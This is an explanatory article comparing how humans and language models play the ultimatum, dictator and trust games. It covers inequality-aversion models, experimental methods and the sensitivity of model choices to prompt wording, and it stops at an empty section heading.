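# Ultimatum, Dictator and Trust Games Played by Language Models and by Humans

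## What are the three games, and how do people play them?

The ultimatum, dictator and trust games are short experiments in which two people, usually anonymous strangers, divide a sum of money under fixed rules. Economists and psychologists use them to measure fairness, altruism, trust and reciprocity, because a player who wants to be generous has to give up money. The ultimatum game goes back to an experiment that Werner Güth and two colleagues published in 1982. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave the trust game its standard form in 1995.

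Since 2022, researchers have also tested language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on these games. Some models share money much as people do. Their generosity could come from something like a wish to help or to be fair, or they could be reproducing the answers people typically give. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know which choices the rules reward and how people play.

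### The rules and the self-interested benchmark

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give the other, the recipient. The recipient has no move, so a dictator who gives $3 keeps $7.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split of the $10, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts an offer of $3, the proposer gets the other $7. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Some experimenters ask responders to commit, before they see any offer, to the smallest share they will take, called the minimum acceptable offer. Economists call this procedure the strategy method.

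In the trust game, a trustor receives $10 and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. If the trustor sends $5, the trustee gets $15; if the trustee then returns $6, the trustor finishes with $11 and the trustee with $9. The pair earns the most in total when the trustor sends all $10, which becomes $30, but the trustor cannot make the trustee return any of it.

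Economists compare real play with a benchmark in which each player cares only about their own money and expects the same of the other. They find this benchmark by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working backward. The dictator game has only one decision, and the benchmark dictator keeps all $10. In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last and accepts one cent because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who foresees this offers one cent. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) gives the formal version for a sum that players can divide as finely as they like. In that version, the proposer offers zero and the responder accepts, having nothing to gain by refusing. In the trust game, the trustee moves last and returns nothing, because every dollar returned is a dollar lost. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing.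 *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in trust games, uses this outcome as its benchmark. Real people typically depart from it.

The benchmark assumes that players are selfish and that they expect others to be selfish, and it can fail if either assumption is wrong. A proposer who cares only about money will still offer $4 if responders tend to reject $1. A selfish trustor will send money to a trustee who seems likely to repay it. Dictators, responders and trustees move last, so in a single anonymous game a mistaken guess about the other player cannot explain their choices.

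These rules determine what each role is usually taken to measure. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) treats the dictator's gift as a measure of how far fairness and altruism move a person away from self-interest, and behavior in both ultimatum roles as a measure of fairness preferences. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) treats the amount sent in the trust game as a measure of trust, and the trustee's repayment as a measure of trustworthiness, a form of reciprocity (responding to kind or unkind acts with the same).

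These labels imply more than the choices show. A choice that gives weight to the other player's payoff is evidence of a social preference, which here means only a regularity in behaviour, whatever its cause. Attributing prosocial motivation goes further, because it assumes an inner state that makes the player act for the other's good or for the sake of fairness. Economists dispute how far giving reveals such a motivation even in people.

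### How people play

In Güth's 1982 experiment, proposers offered 36.7% of the money on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Results over the next two decades were similar. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer about 40% of the money and responders reject about 16% of offers. It excluded studies that didn't use real money, which matters for comparisons with language models because their winnings are normally imaginary.

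Offers cluster tightly. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, with 875 observations, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the pie, fewer than 4% were below 20%, and almost none were above half. Raising the stakes changes offers little. In one Indonesian experiment the pie was worth three months of a participant's income, and 57% of proposers still offered between 40% and 50%. Responders are more sensitive to stakes, and reject less when more money is involved. They also reject more under the strategy method than when they answer an actual offer, by about 13 percentage points according to the 2003 working version of the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues.

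Dictators give less than proposers offer. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred dictator experiments, the average gift was about 28% of the money. Bin Tareaf (2026) uses that figure as the human benchmark for models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. A model that always gave 28% would match the human mean, but almost no human dictator gives that amount. In Engel's pooled data, roughly 36% of dictators gave nothing and about 17% gave exactly half. These shares vary considerably between experiments. In one that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% gave nothing, 60% gave something but less than half, and 20% gave half; in another, the shares were 40%, 20% and 40%.

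Dictators give 28% on average, compared with the 40% that proposers offer in the ultimatum game, which suggests that proposers offer partly out of fairness and partly out of fear of rejection. The comparison is crude because the averages come from different experiments with different participants. How much dictators give also depends on their other options. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014, and according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, his results held up with one important exception. Zhang and Ortmann found a substantial effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, where Engel had found no significant effect.

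*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. According to *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), it found that trustors sent 50% of their money on average and trustees returned 37% of what they had available. When the experimenter triples the money sent and the trustee starts with nothing, the trustor breaks even at a return of one third, so a 37% return gives only a small profit. If the trustor sends $5, the trustee receives $15 and returns $5.55, which leaves the trustor 55 cents ahead.

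Kovacs and colleagues ran the trust game with 7,236 people in samples representative of the populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. Trustors sent 60%, and trustees returned 34% of the available amount. In this version, the trustee also started with 10 units of money, which count toward the available amount. A trustee who receives 18 units after a transfer of 6 therefore has 28, and 34% of that is about 9.5 units. If only the 18 units counted, 34% would be about 6. Percentages from different trust games are comparable only when the denominators match, which is easy to overlook when comparing a language model's return rate with a human one.

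Play can differ considerably between populations, and the pooled averages draw heavily on some groups. In 64% of the ultimatum results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, the participants were mainly economics or business students. To illustrate the variation in offers, they cite an average of 26% from 21 participants in Peru dividing $160, and one of 51% from 11 participants in Japan dividing $50. When they grouped the results by world region, average offers did not differ significantly, but responders in Asia rejected significantly more often than responders in the United States. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) ran the games in 15 small-scale societies. Barr and co-authors note significant variation in both mean offers and rejections in that project's ultimatum data, of a kind earlier studies had not shown.

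It is less clear why societies differ. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of ultimatum and dictator games, contrasts two findings. Offers in both games rise with market integration (how much people rely on buying and selling in daily life), but Engel found that dictators gave more in less developed countries, where markets usually play a smaller part. Claims about "what humans do" in these games therefore describe what a particular mix of participants did. They are still useful, as long as 40% or 28% is not treated as a constant of human nature.

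### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed the best-known account of why people depart from the benchmark. They kept the assumption that players are rational and changed what the players want. Some people, in their model, dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them more when they are the one who is behind. With two players, the utility of a player is

U = own payoff − a × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − b × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

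The number a (alpha in the original) measures the dislike of being behind, and b (beta) the dislike of being ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time, and neither applies when the payoffs are equal. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a and lies between 0 and 1. A player with b = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead over someone else, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. If a and b are both zero, the player cares only about their own payoff.

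Suppose a responder is offered a share s of a pie of size 1, where s is less than half. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so the responder's utility is zero. Accepting gives the responder s and the proposer 1 − s, which puts the responder behind by 1 − 2s and makes the utility s − a(1 − 2s). The responder accepts when this is at least zero, which happens when s is at least a/(1 + 2a). For a = 0.5, the threshold is 25%. An offer of $2 out of $10 leaves the responder $6 behind and yields 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the responder rejects it. An offer of $3 yields 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the responder accepts it. The threshold stays below one half however large a becomes, so the model predicts that nobody rejects an equal split.

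The model implies that a proposer's offer may not be a sign of kindness. Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30% of responders have a = 0, 30% have a = 0.5, 30% have a = 1 and 10% have a = 4, values chosen to fit the ultimatum evidence. The table shows what a proposer with no concern for the responder would earn on average from this population, if responders accept whenever they are indifferent.

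| Offer out of $10 | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $3.00 |
| $2.50 | 60% | $4.50 |
| $3.33 | 90% | $6.00 |
| $4.44 | 100% | $5.56 |
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |

The most profitable offer in the ultimatum game is a third of the pie. An entirely selfish proposer who understands responders will make that offer, so self-interest can explain much of the apparent generosity in the game.

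The recipient can't reject the dictator's offer, so the dictator's choice depends only on b, the weight on the dislike of being ahead. Up to the equal split, each dollar given costs the dictator $1 and narrows the lead by $2, which changes the dictator's utility by 2b − 1. The dictator therefore gives half if b exceeds 0.5 and nothing if b is below 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt say that the data contradict this prediction, since many dictators give something in between. To account for this, they let the dislike of being ahead grow with the size of the lead, so that a dictator gives the first few dollars and keeps the rest.

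The same arithmetic applies to a trustee. Suppose a trustor keeps $5 and sends $5, which becomes $15. A trustee with b above 0.5 returns $5, and both end with $10. If the trustor sends all $10, the same trustee returns $15 of the $30. The trustee returns more when the trustor sends more, as someone who wanted to reward trust would, though the formula has no term for trust or gratitude. Fehr and Schmidt deliberately left out intentions to keep the model tractable, and they acknowledge that intentions matter to real players.

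*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for a and 0.331 for b. With that value of a, the formula gives a rejection threshold of about 24%, close to the worked example. Because the average b is below 0.5, a dictator with exactly average preferences would keep everything. Real dictators give 28% on average because people differ widely, and perhaps because the straight-line formula is wrong. About 40% of the estimates of a were zero or negative. Estimates of a were also higher in strategic games than in one-person choices, while estimates of b were lower. A stable trait should not shift with the task, so it is better to treat the parameters as a summary of choices in a given setting. Researchers can fit them to a language model's answers as easily as to a student's.

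### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers cut a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust billions of internal numbers until the program is good at predicting each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model continues any text it is given. After the instructions of an ultimatum game, it writes whatever tends to follow such text, and its training text probably includes write-ups of the experiments themselves. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. People or a program score its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Some post-training, much of it on problems with checkable solutions, produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In a game, it can use this to work through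 the payoffs before naming a sum.

The same model can answer the same question differently each time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model playing the dictator game puts 70% on "5" and 30% on "3", it will give $5 in about seven games out of ten. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software pick less likely tokens more often, while at a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely one and the answers hardly vary. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model plays, so researchers repeat the game and report the average and the spread. Bin Tareaf, for example, ran each bargaining game 50 times per run at a temperature of 0.7.

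## How is a language model made to play, and when does it count as playing like a person?

To have a language model play one of these games, a researcher sends it the written rules and records the sum in its reply. The researcher then needs a standard for deciding whether the model's choices resemble human ones. Different standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### A single run

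A system prompt usually sets the model's general role, often with the stock sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a user prompt describes the game. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to divide $100 with another player, who would receive whatever it gave them. They asked for a single amount in square brackets so that a program could find it, and they checked the results by hand. In the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, about 1% of GPT-4's replies and 13% of GPT-3.5's contained no usable answer, for instance because the model declined to play, and Mei and colleagues left those replies out.

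The answer format can change a model's choice. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) demand only an integer, so a model can't work through the payoffs before answering unless it has a separate reasoning stage. When Mei and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for an explanation, its average gift in the dictator game rose from $35 to $46. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) let four models name any amount and then made them pick from a list of 21. The list changed the choices significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and role. Even neutral rewording can change how much a model gives, as the next section shows.

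A model's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so researchers normally start a new conversation for each run. Mei and colleagues showed this effect by having GPT-4 play both ultimatum roles in one session. When it played only the responder, GPT-4 usually named either $1 or $50 as its minimum acceptable offer. After it had played the proposer, the $50 answers fell toward $20 and the median was $15.

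The researcher then repeats the run. Mei and colleagues did 30 runs per role, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 50, and Wang and colleagues used 100. A small number of runs can easily miss rare choices. If a model makes some choice one time in twenty, the chance that it never appears is 21% in 30 runs but less than 1% in 100. However, a hundred runs are repeated draws from one program, which is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people.

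When the answer is a single word, researchers can read the probability of each answer directly instead of running the same prompt many times. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early study of simulated participants, recorded the probability that a model would continue the text of an ultimatum game with "accept" or "reject". This is harder with a reasoning model, because the probability of its answer depends on the chain of thought it happens to write first.

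The models play for no real money, although some prompts promise them a payoff. Hypothetical and real stakes can affect people differently. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) cites a finding by Holt and Laury that raising the stakes of a lottery makes people more cautious when the money is real but does not change their caution when it is hypothetical. The larger problem is that a model loses nothing by giving away $50, which limits what the gift can show.

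### Choosing, advising, acting and predicting

Studies of "language models playing the dictator game" may have asked the models for quite different things. Mei and colleagues asked the model to choose for itself. Its answers show the default behaviour of the assistant the developer trained, and they are the most direct evidence of whether the model has a social preference.

When a model gives advice, the money at stake is the user's. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* reports how much GPT-3.5 recommended that a dictator or a proposer send. A generous recommendation costs the user money, so training that rewards serving the user could make a model's advice less generous than its own play. The user's money is also at stake when a model makes the choice for them. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had GPT-4o make economic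 choices on behalf of a human user and paid people to predict them. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

A researcher can also ask the model to play a described person. The 2022 study named a proposer and a responder in each prompt and varied their gender. Its largest model accepted an offer of $2 out of $10 about 60% of the time when a woman made the offer to a man, and about 20% of the time when a man made it to a woman. Those numbers reflect how the model depicts men and women, not necessarily what it would choose if the prompt gave no names. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), Jackson, Manning and colleagues gave a model trait scores, such as 2 out of 5 for altruism, and searched for the scores that best reproduced 119,147 human decisions in economic games. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication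 and trust) were enough for a close match. They warn that a good fit does not by itself establish people's motives.

The last kind of request is to predict what people do. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator experiments and asked how many participants had made each choice. This tests knowledge of human behavior rather than the model's own play, since a model can correctly predict that a third of dictators give nothing and still give half when it is the dictator.

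Some prompts ask a model both to imitate a person and to make its own choice. In a set of budgeting tasks, Wang and colleagues told models to act as "a human decision maker" and also to pick the solutions "that you like most". A generous answer could reflect the model's own default or its idea of how a typical human behaves. The standard "helpful assistant" prompt also assigns a role, and a helpful one, so prompts like these can't show what a model would choose without a role.

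### When are two sets of choices alike?

The easiest standard is the mean, but it can badly mislead. A model that gives $28 out of $100 in every dictator game would match the human mean in Engel's data, yet no human population plays that way. In those data, 36 dictators in 100 give nothing and 17 give $50, so the other 47 must give about $41 on average to bring the mean to $28.

A stricter standard compares whole distributions. Researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in choices that would turn one distribution into the other. For the constant model, which always gives $28, this is the average gap between a human gift and $28. The 36% of dictators who give nothing are each $28 away, so they add 0.36 × $28, or about $10, to the average. Because $28 is also the human mean, gifts above it add as much to the average as gifts below it. The distance is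 therefore at least $20, even though the means are equal.

Another standard is whether a model's choices move in the same direction as people's when the game changes. The average human offer rises from about 28% in the dictator game to 40% in the ultimatum game, while the constant model stays at 28%. A model that gave $50 as dictator and $60 as proposer would miss both human averages but meet this standard. This standard is more useful than the others for studying where generosity comes from, because a model repeating a single memorised number would not change its offer when the payoffs changed. It isn't conclusive, since a model could have memorised both averages.

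All of these comparisons must also account for sampling error. Many studies report that a model does not differ significantly from people, but with 30 noisy runs even a large difference can fail to reach significance. A formal equivalence test instead requires evidence of similarity. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, say 5 percentage points, and calls the means equivalent only if the confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside it. An interval from −2 to 8 points fails even though it includes zero, while an interval from 1 to 4 passes even though the difference is statistically significant. The margin has to be narrow, because with a margin of 25 points, a model that always gives half could count as equivalent to human dictators. A later section describes experiments from August 2026 that combine equivalence tests with games whose payoffs were changed so that the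 familiar human answer no longer fits.

### The Turing test of Mei and colleagues

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) uses another standard, named after Alan Turing's proposal that a questioner should try to tell a machine from a person. Its main subjects were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers have long since replaced both, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies reuse the method and the human data.

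The human choices came from 88,595 people in 59 countries who played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments, between 2015 and 2023. Most were college or high school students, and 57% of the sessions were in the United States. The models played the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, as well as a public goods game about contributing to a shared fund, a repeated prisoner's dilemma about cooperating with a partner, and a "bomb" game about risk. The six games had eight roles, counting both roles in the ultimatum and trust games.

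The test draws one choice at random from the model's runs and one from the human players. The model wins if its choice is more common among humans, and ties if the two choices are equally common, which usually means they are identical. Mei and colleagues repeated the draw 10,000 times. When two random humans are compared this way, each wins 39.5% of the time on average, and they tie the rest of the time.

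| Role | GPT-4 wins / ties / loses (%) | GPT-3.5 wins / ties / loses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6 / 20.6 / 33.9 | 14.3 / 10.4 / 75.4 |
| Proposer | 66.1 / 33.9 / 0 | 34.9 / 19.5 / 45.6 |
| Responder | 38.8 / 18.6 / 42.6 | 23.9 / 12.8 / 63.3 |
| Trustor | 24.8 / 10.0 / 65.2 | 22.4 / 9.4 / 68.2 |
| Trustee | 53.0 / 18.6 / 28.4 | 52.5 / 18.0 / 29.5 |
| Average of all eight roles | 45.2 / 23.5 / 31.3 | 30.0 / 24.7 / 45.3 |

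GPT-4 passed because it beat a random human on average, while GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-4 did worst in the prisoner's dilemma, where it won only 3.8% of the draws because it nearly always cooperated and most people did not. It also did poorly as the trustor. It tended to send half its money and never more, whereas many people sent everything.

The test measures whether a single choice looks ordinary, so it cannot establish that a model's behaviour as a whole is human. In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave $50 in all 30 runs. GPT-3.5 gave $35 on average, much closer to the human mean of $26, but lost three quarters of its draws. It lost because it chose amounts such as $30 that few people give, while $50 is one of the most common human gifts. The model that always gives $28 would lose nearly every draw. If giving nothing is the most common human choice, as Engel's data suggest, a model that always kept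 the whole $100 would never lose. Mei and colleagues note in a footnote that a model that always makes the most common human choice always wins or ties, but that a judge who knew how the model behaves would pick it out every time.

Where the models departed from people, they were usually more generous. As trustees holding $150 after a transfer of $50, people returned about $59 on average, GPT-4 $89 and GPT-3.5 $112.50. To summarise such differences, Mei and colleagues assumed that a player maximises

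U = w × own payoff + (1 − w) × partner's payoff

They wrote b for this weight, which is unrelated to the b in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. For each value of w, they calculated the best result a player could expect against human partners and how far the actual choices fell short of it. The shortfall was smallest at w = 0.5 for both models and at w = 0.6 for people, so the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was 0.5 for the models and 0.4 for people.

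That estimate is weaker evidence of kindness than it seems, because the two payoffs in the dictator game always add up to $100, so a player with w = 0.5 is equally content with every split, including keeping it all. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this and also fit a version with square roots of the payoffs, which favours equal splits at w = 0.5 and separates the models from people more clearly. In the ultimatum game the best fit was w = 1, which means complete selfishness. GPT-4's equal offers earned it an expected $46 against human responders, compared with $34 for human proposers, so a purely selfish player would have had good reason to make them.

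### Later models and the same human players

Xie and colleagues ran the same games on five newer chatbots from 2024 and scored them by both the Turing test and the Wasserstein distance. In the Turing test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of its draws, more than GPT-4 had. All five chatbots were far from the human distribution, at distances of 20 to 24, while Llama and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 apart. Each chatbot concentrated on a few popular answers and left out most of the variety in people's choices. An older version of GPT-3.5 matched the human distribution most closely, probably because its choices were more varied.

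Models from 2026 show a similar weakness when the task is to predict how people behave. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly on MobLab data. General-purpose models predicted population means better than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the human data from Mei and colleagues. They collected 100 valid answers for each role and did not include the trust game. In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did, and GPT-4o gave $50 every time. In the ultimatum game, only Qwen offered significantly more than people did as proposer. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would, and GPT-4o's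 minimum acceptable offer was $1 in all 100 runs.

GPT-4o passed the Turing test in every role, DeepSeek and Qwen each failed in one, and Llama failed in two. The order almost reverses if the models are ranked by how closely the spread of their choices matches people's. On a measure of spread where people score 0.231, Llama scored 0.218, Qwen 0.110, GPT-4o 0.054 and DeepSeek 0.030.

GPT-4o even passed as a responder when it accepted as little as $1, which fewer than a fifth of the human players would do. Human demands are spread over many amounts, so $1 is presumably still one of the more common answers. GPT-4o's choices as responder and dictator are hard to reconcile with human inequality aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting $1 out of $100 requires a, the dislike of being behind, to be no more than about 0.01. Giving half as dictator requires b, the dislike of being ahead,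 to be at least 0.5. Together, the choices imply that b exceeds a, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out for people. This pattern could come from training to put others first, or from two memorised answers, an equal split for the dictator question and the game theory textbook's minimum for the responder question.

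## How much do language models give in the dictator game?

Most models tested as dictators give about half the money, compared with a human average of about 28%. A few give nothing, and some switch between nothing and half depending on how the researcher describes the game.

In 2023, Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half, which they interpreted as fairness, according to *Uncovering the fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafai, 2025), a later study that repeated the experiment. Mei and colleagues used a different prompt and found that GPT-3.5 gave away only 35% on average. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) notes that John Horton's 2023 experiments showed that models respond differently when the researcher assigns them different preferences or starting sums. Later studies have therefore tested how stable the equal split is and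 which features of the game produce it.

### Rewording the game

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in *Benevolent Dictators?*: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand so that the results would not depend on a single prompt, and ran each one ten times, which gave up to 100 answers per model in each condition. The standard condition used a $10 stake and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

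They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, one at a time, with eight variants of each. One system prompt was empty, three were very short, and four were the long prompts used by the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The amounts ranged from low to high, and some had 10 or 20 decimal places. The units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice.

Most models centered on an equal split in all of these conditions. When they did not split equally, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did. One weakness of the design is that each model converted its own free-text answer into the amounts kept and given, and no second judge checked the conversions. If a model swapped the two numbers, a selfish answer would be recorded as a generous one.

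The models differed greatly in how much the wording affected them. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split in every condition. Gemini's gifts changed sharply with subtle changes to the instructions, and it was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", the same currency. A settled attitude toward sharing probably wouldn't depend on an abbreviation. Gemini also gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. Einwiller and colleagues don't report how much of the variation comes from rewording alone. Each of their plots pools the ten versions of the instructions, so it mixes the effect of wording with the ordinary randomness of the model's answers.

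Short system prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. The long DeepSeek prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama markedly more generous, and the Grok prompt did the same for all of these except DeepSeek. The Claude prompt had no significant effect on any model. The paper also lists Llama among the models that system prompts did not significantly affect, which seems to contradict the results for the DeepSeek and Grok prompts. Commercial chatbots usually have long system prompts like these, so a test with a one-line prompt may not show how the product would play.

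Other studies have found similar instability. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) found that how closely models resembled people varied with the model and the wording of the prompt, with no clear pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models with a thinking mode switched on gave more after the experimenters induced sadness, as people do. Without the thinking mode, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

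### Playing, advising and trading

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and varied the model's position in the game. In one version, the model advised a dictator called Player A. In another, it played Player A. In a third, the prompt addressed the model directly as the dictator, and the recipient was the user in the example they print. They also varied the size of the pot and whether they asked for a rationale, but neither had much effect on most models. Their regression estimates imply roughly the following gifts when the prompt doesn't ask for a rationale.

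| Model | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
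| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models advised Player A to give almost nothing, but gave about half when they were Player A. This is consistent with training to serve a client making advice less generous than play, although Phi 4 and OLMo 2 show no such gap. The two Mistral Small models also gave much less when the researchers addressed them directly. The user receives the money in that version, so the models should have given more if they had been giving mainly to please the user.

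In this experiment, unusually, the recipient could reject the offer, in which case the dictator kept the whole pot. A selfish dictator should still offer nothing, but the wording closely resembles the ultimatum game, and some of the models seem to have confused the two. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 explained its low offer by writing "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Neither reason makes sense when the dictator profits from a rejection. If these explanations reflect how the models chose their offers, some of the apparent generosity and some of Gemma's selfishness were strategies for the ultimatum game.

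Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount of any size on a position, and receives the full market value if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs match the dictator's, but both Llama 4 models now offered nothing. Other models' offers also moved toward zero under similar disguises. Cook and colleagues attribute the shift at least partly to the models no longer drawing on their knowledge of the academic literature. But the disguise also removes the social situation. A fair-minded person who would share a windfall with a stranger might see no reason to give an institutional buyer a discount, so the shift could reflect less recall of published experiments, a sensible reading of the context, or both.

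Assigning the models a character had less effect. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 fictional personas, with details such as age, occupation and home town. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other models. Cook and colleagues could also shift the gifts toward zero or toward half by changing a model's internal activity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, described in a later section, looks for the internal features behind giving by comparing prompts that differ in one word, "generous" or "selfish".

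### Changing the price of giving

An equal split has at least three possible explanations. The dictator may care about the recipient's payoff, dislike being ahead, or be drawn to 50/50 as an obvious answer, which economists call a focal point. The standard game can't distinguish between them. The sum is fixed, so every dollar given to the recipient also narrows the gap by two dollars. As Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, this makes giving to the other player and reducing inequality the same act.

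The explanations come apart when the experimenter changes the price of giving. Suppose that the dictator has $10 and that each dollar given becomes m dollars for the recipient. A dictator who gives g keeps 10 − g, and the recipient gets m × g. Three dictators who behave identically in the standard game will now differ:

- The first always gives half of the $10.
- The second follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula with b = 0.8, a strong dislike of being ahead. Each dollar given costs $1 and narrows the lead by 1 + m dollars, so this dictator gives until the payoffs are equal, which happens at g = 10/(1 + m).
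- The third maximizes √(own payoff) + √(recipient's payoff). This dictator values both payoffs, though each extra dollar counts for less, and has no separate concern about the gap. The best gift is g = 10m/(1 + m).

| Value to the recipient of each dollar given | Always gives half | Dislikes being ahead | Values both payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $5.00 | $6.67 | $3.33 |
| $1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
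| $3 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $7.50 |

When the recipient gets three dollars for each dollar given, the dictator who dislikes being ahead gives only $2.50, because both players then have $7.50. The dictator who values both payoffs gives more, because each dollar the recipient gets now costs the dictator less, and the recipient ends up with $22.50.

Dodivers and Rafai applied this idea to ChatGPT by adding a multiplier to Brookins and DeBacker's game. They concluded that ChatGPT-3.5's gifts reflected a focal point and not fairness, contrary to the original interpretation. ChatGPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than inequality aversion. So models that split the money evenly in the standard game can respond differently when the payoffs change, and the newer model's choices are harder to explain as a fixed habit of answering "half".

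The test relies on assumptions about how a player values money. An altruist who maximized the sum of the logarithms of the two payoffs would give $5 at every multiplier, just as someone following a focal point would. A program that maximized the total payout would also give more when the multiplier was high. ChatGPT-4o's choices are evidence of a social preference that puts weight on the recipient's payoff, but several processes could produce that preference.

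Cook and colleagues tried to measure inequality aversion without changing the price of giving. They fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to gifts from a fixed pot, adding a noise term for randomness in the answers. For eight of the nine models they could fit, they estimated b, the dislike of being ahead, at between about 1.5 and 3.7. The human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.33. Cook and colleagues conclude that models are considerably more averse to inequality than people.

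The direction of that comparison is plausible, since a dictator who follows the formula and gives half must have a b of at least 0.5. The size of the estimates means much less, because in a fixed-pot game the formula determines only how quickly utility falls, relative to the noise, as a gift moves above or below half. Those two slopes can't determine three unknowns (a, b and the noise). For example, a dictator with a = 0, b = 1 and a noise of 1 would choose every gift exactly as often as one with a = 0.5, b = 1.5 and a noise of 2. Taken literally, the estimates also imply that the models would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead over the recipient, which they can't do when the pot is fixed.

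Stanley and colleagues had participants choose between pairs of allocations in which the two players' payoffs varied independently. Most put some weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assume. GPT-4o's choices as dictator and responder imply the same reversal, so they may be closer to human behavior than Fehr and Schmidt's assumption suggests.

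### How far the models differ from people

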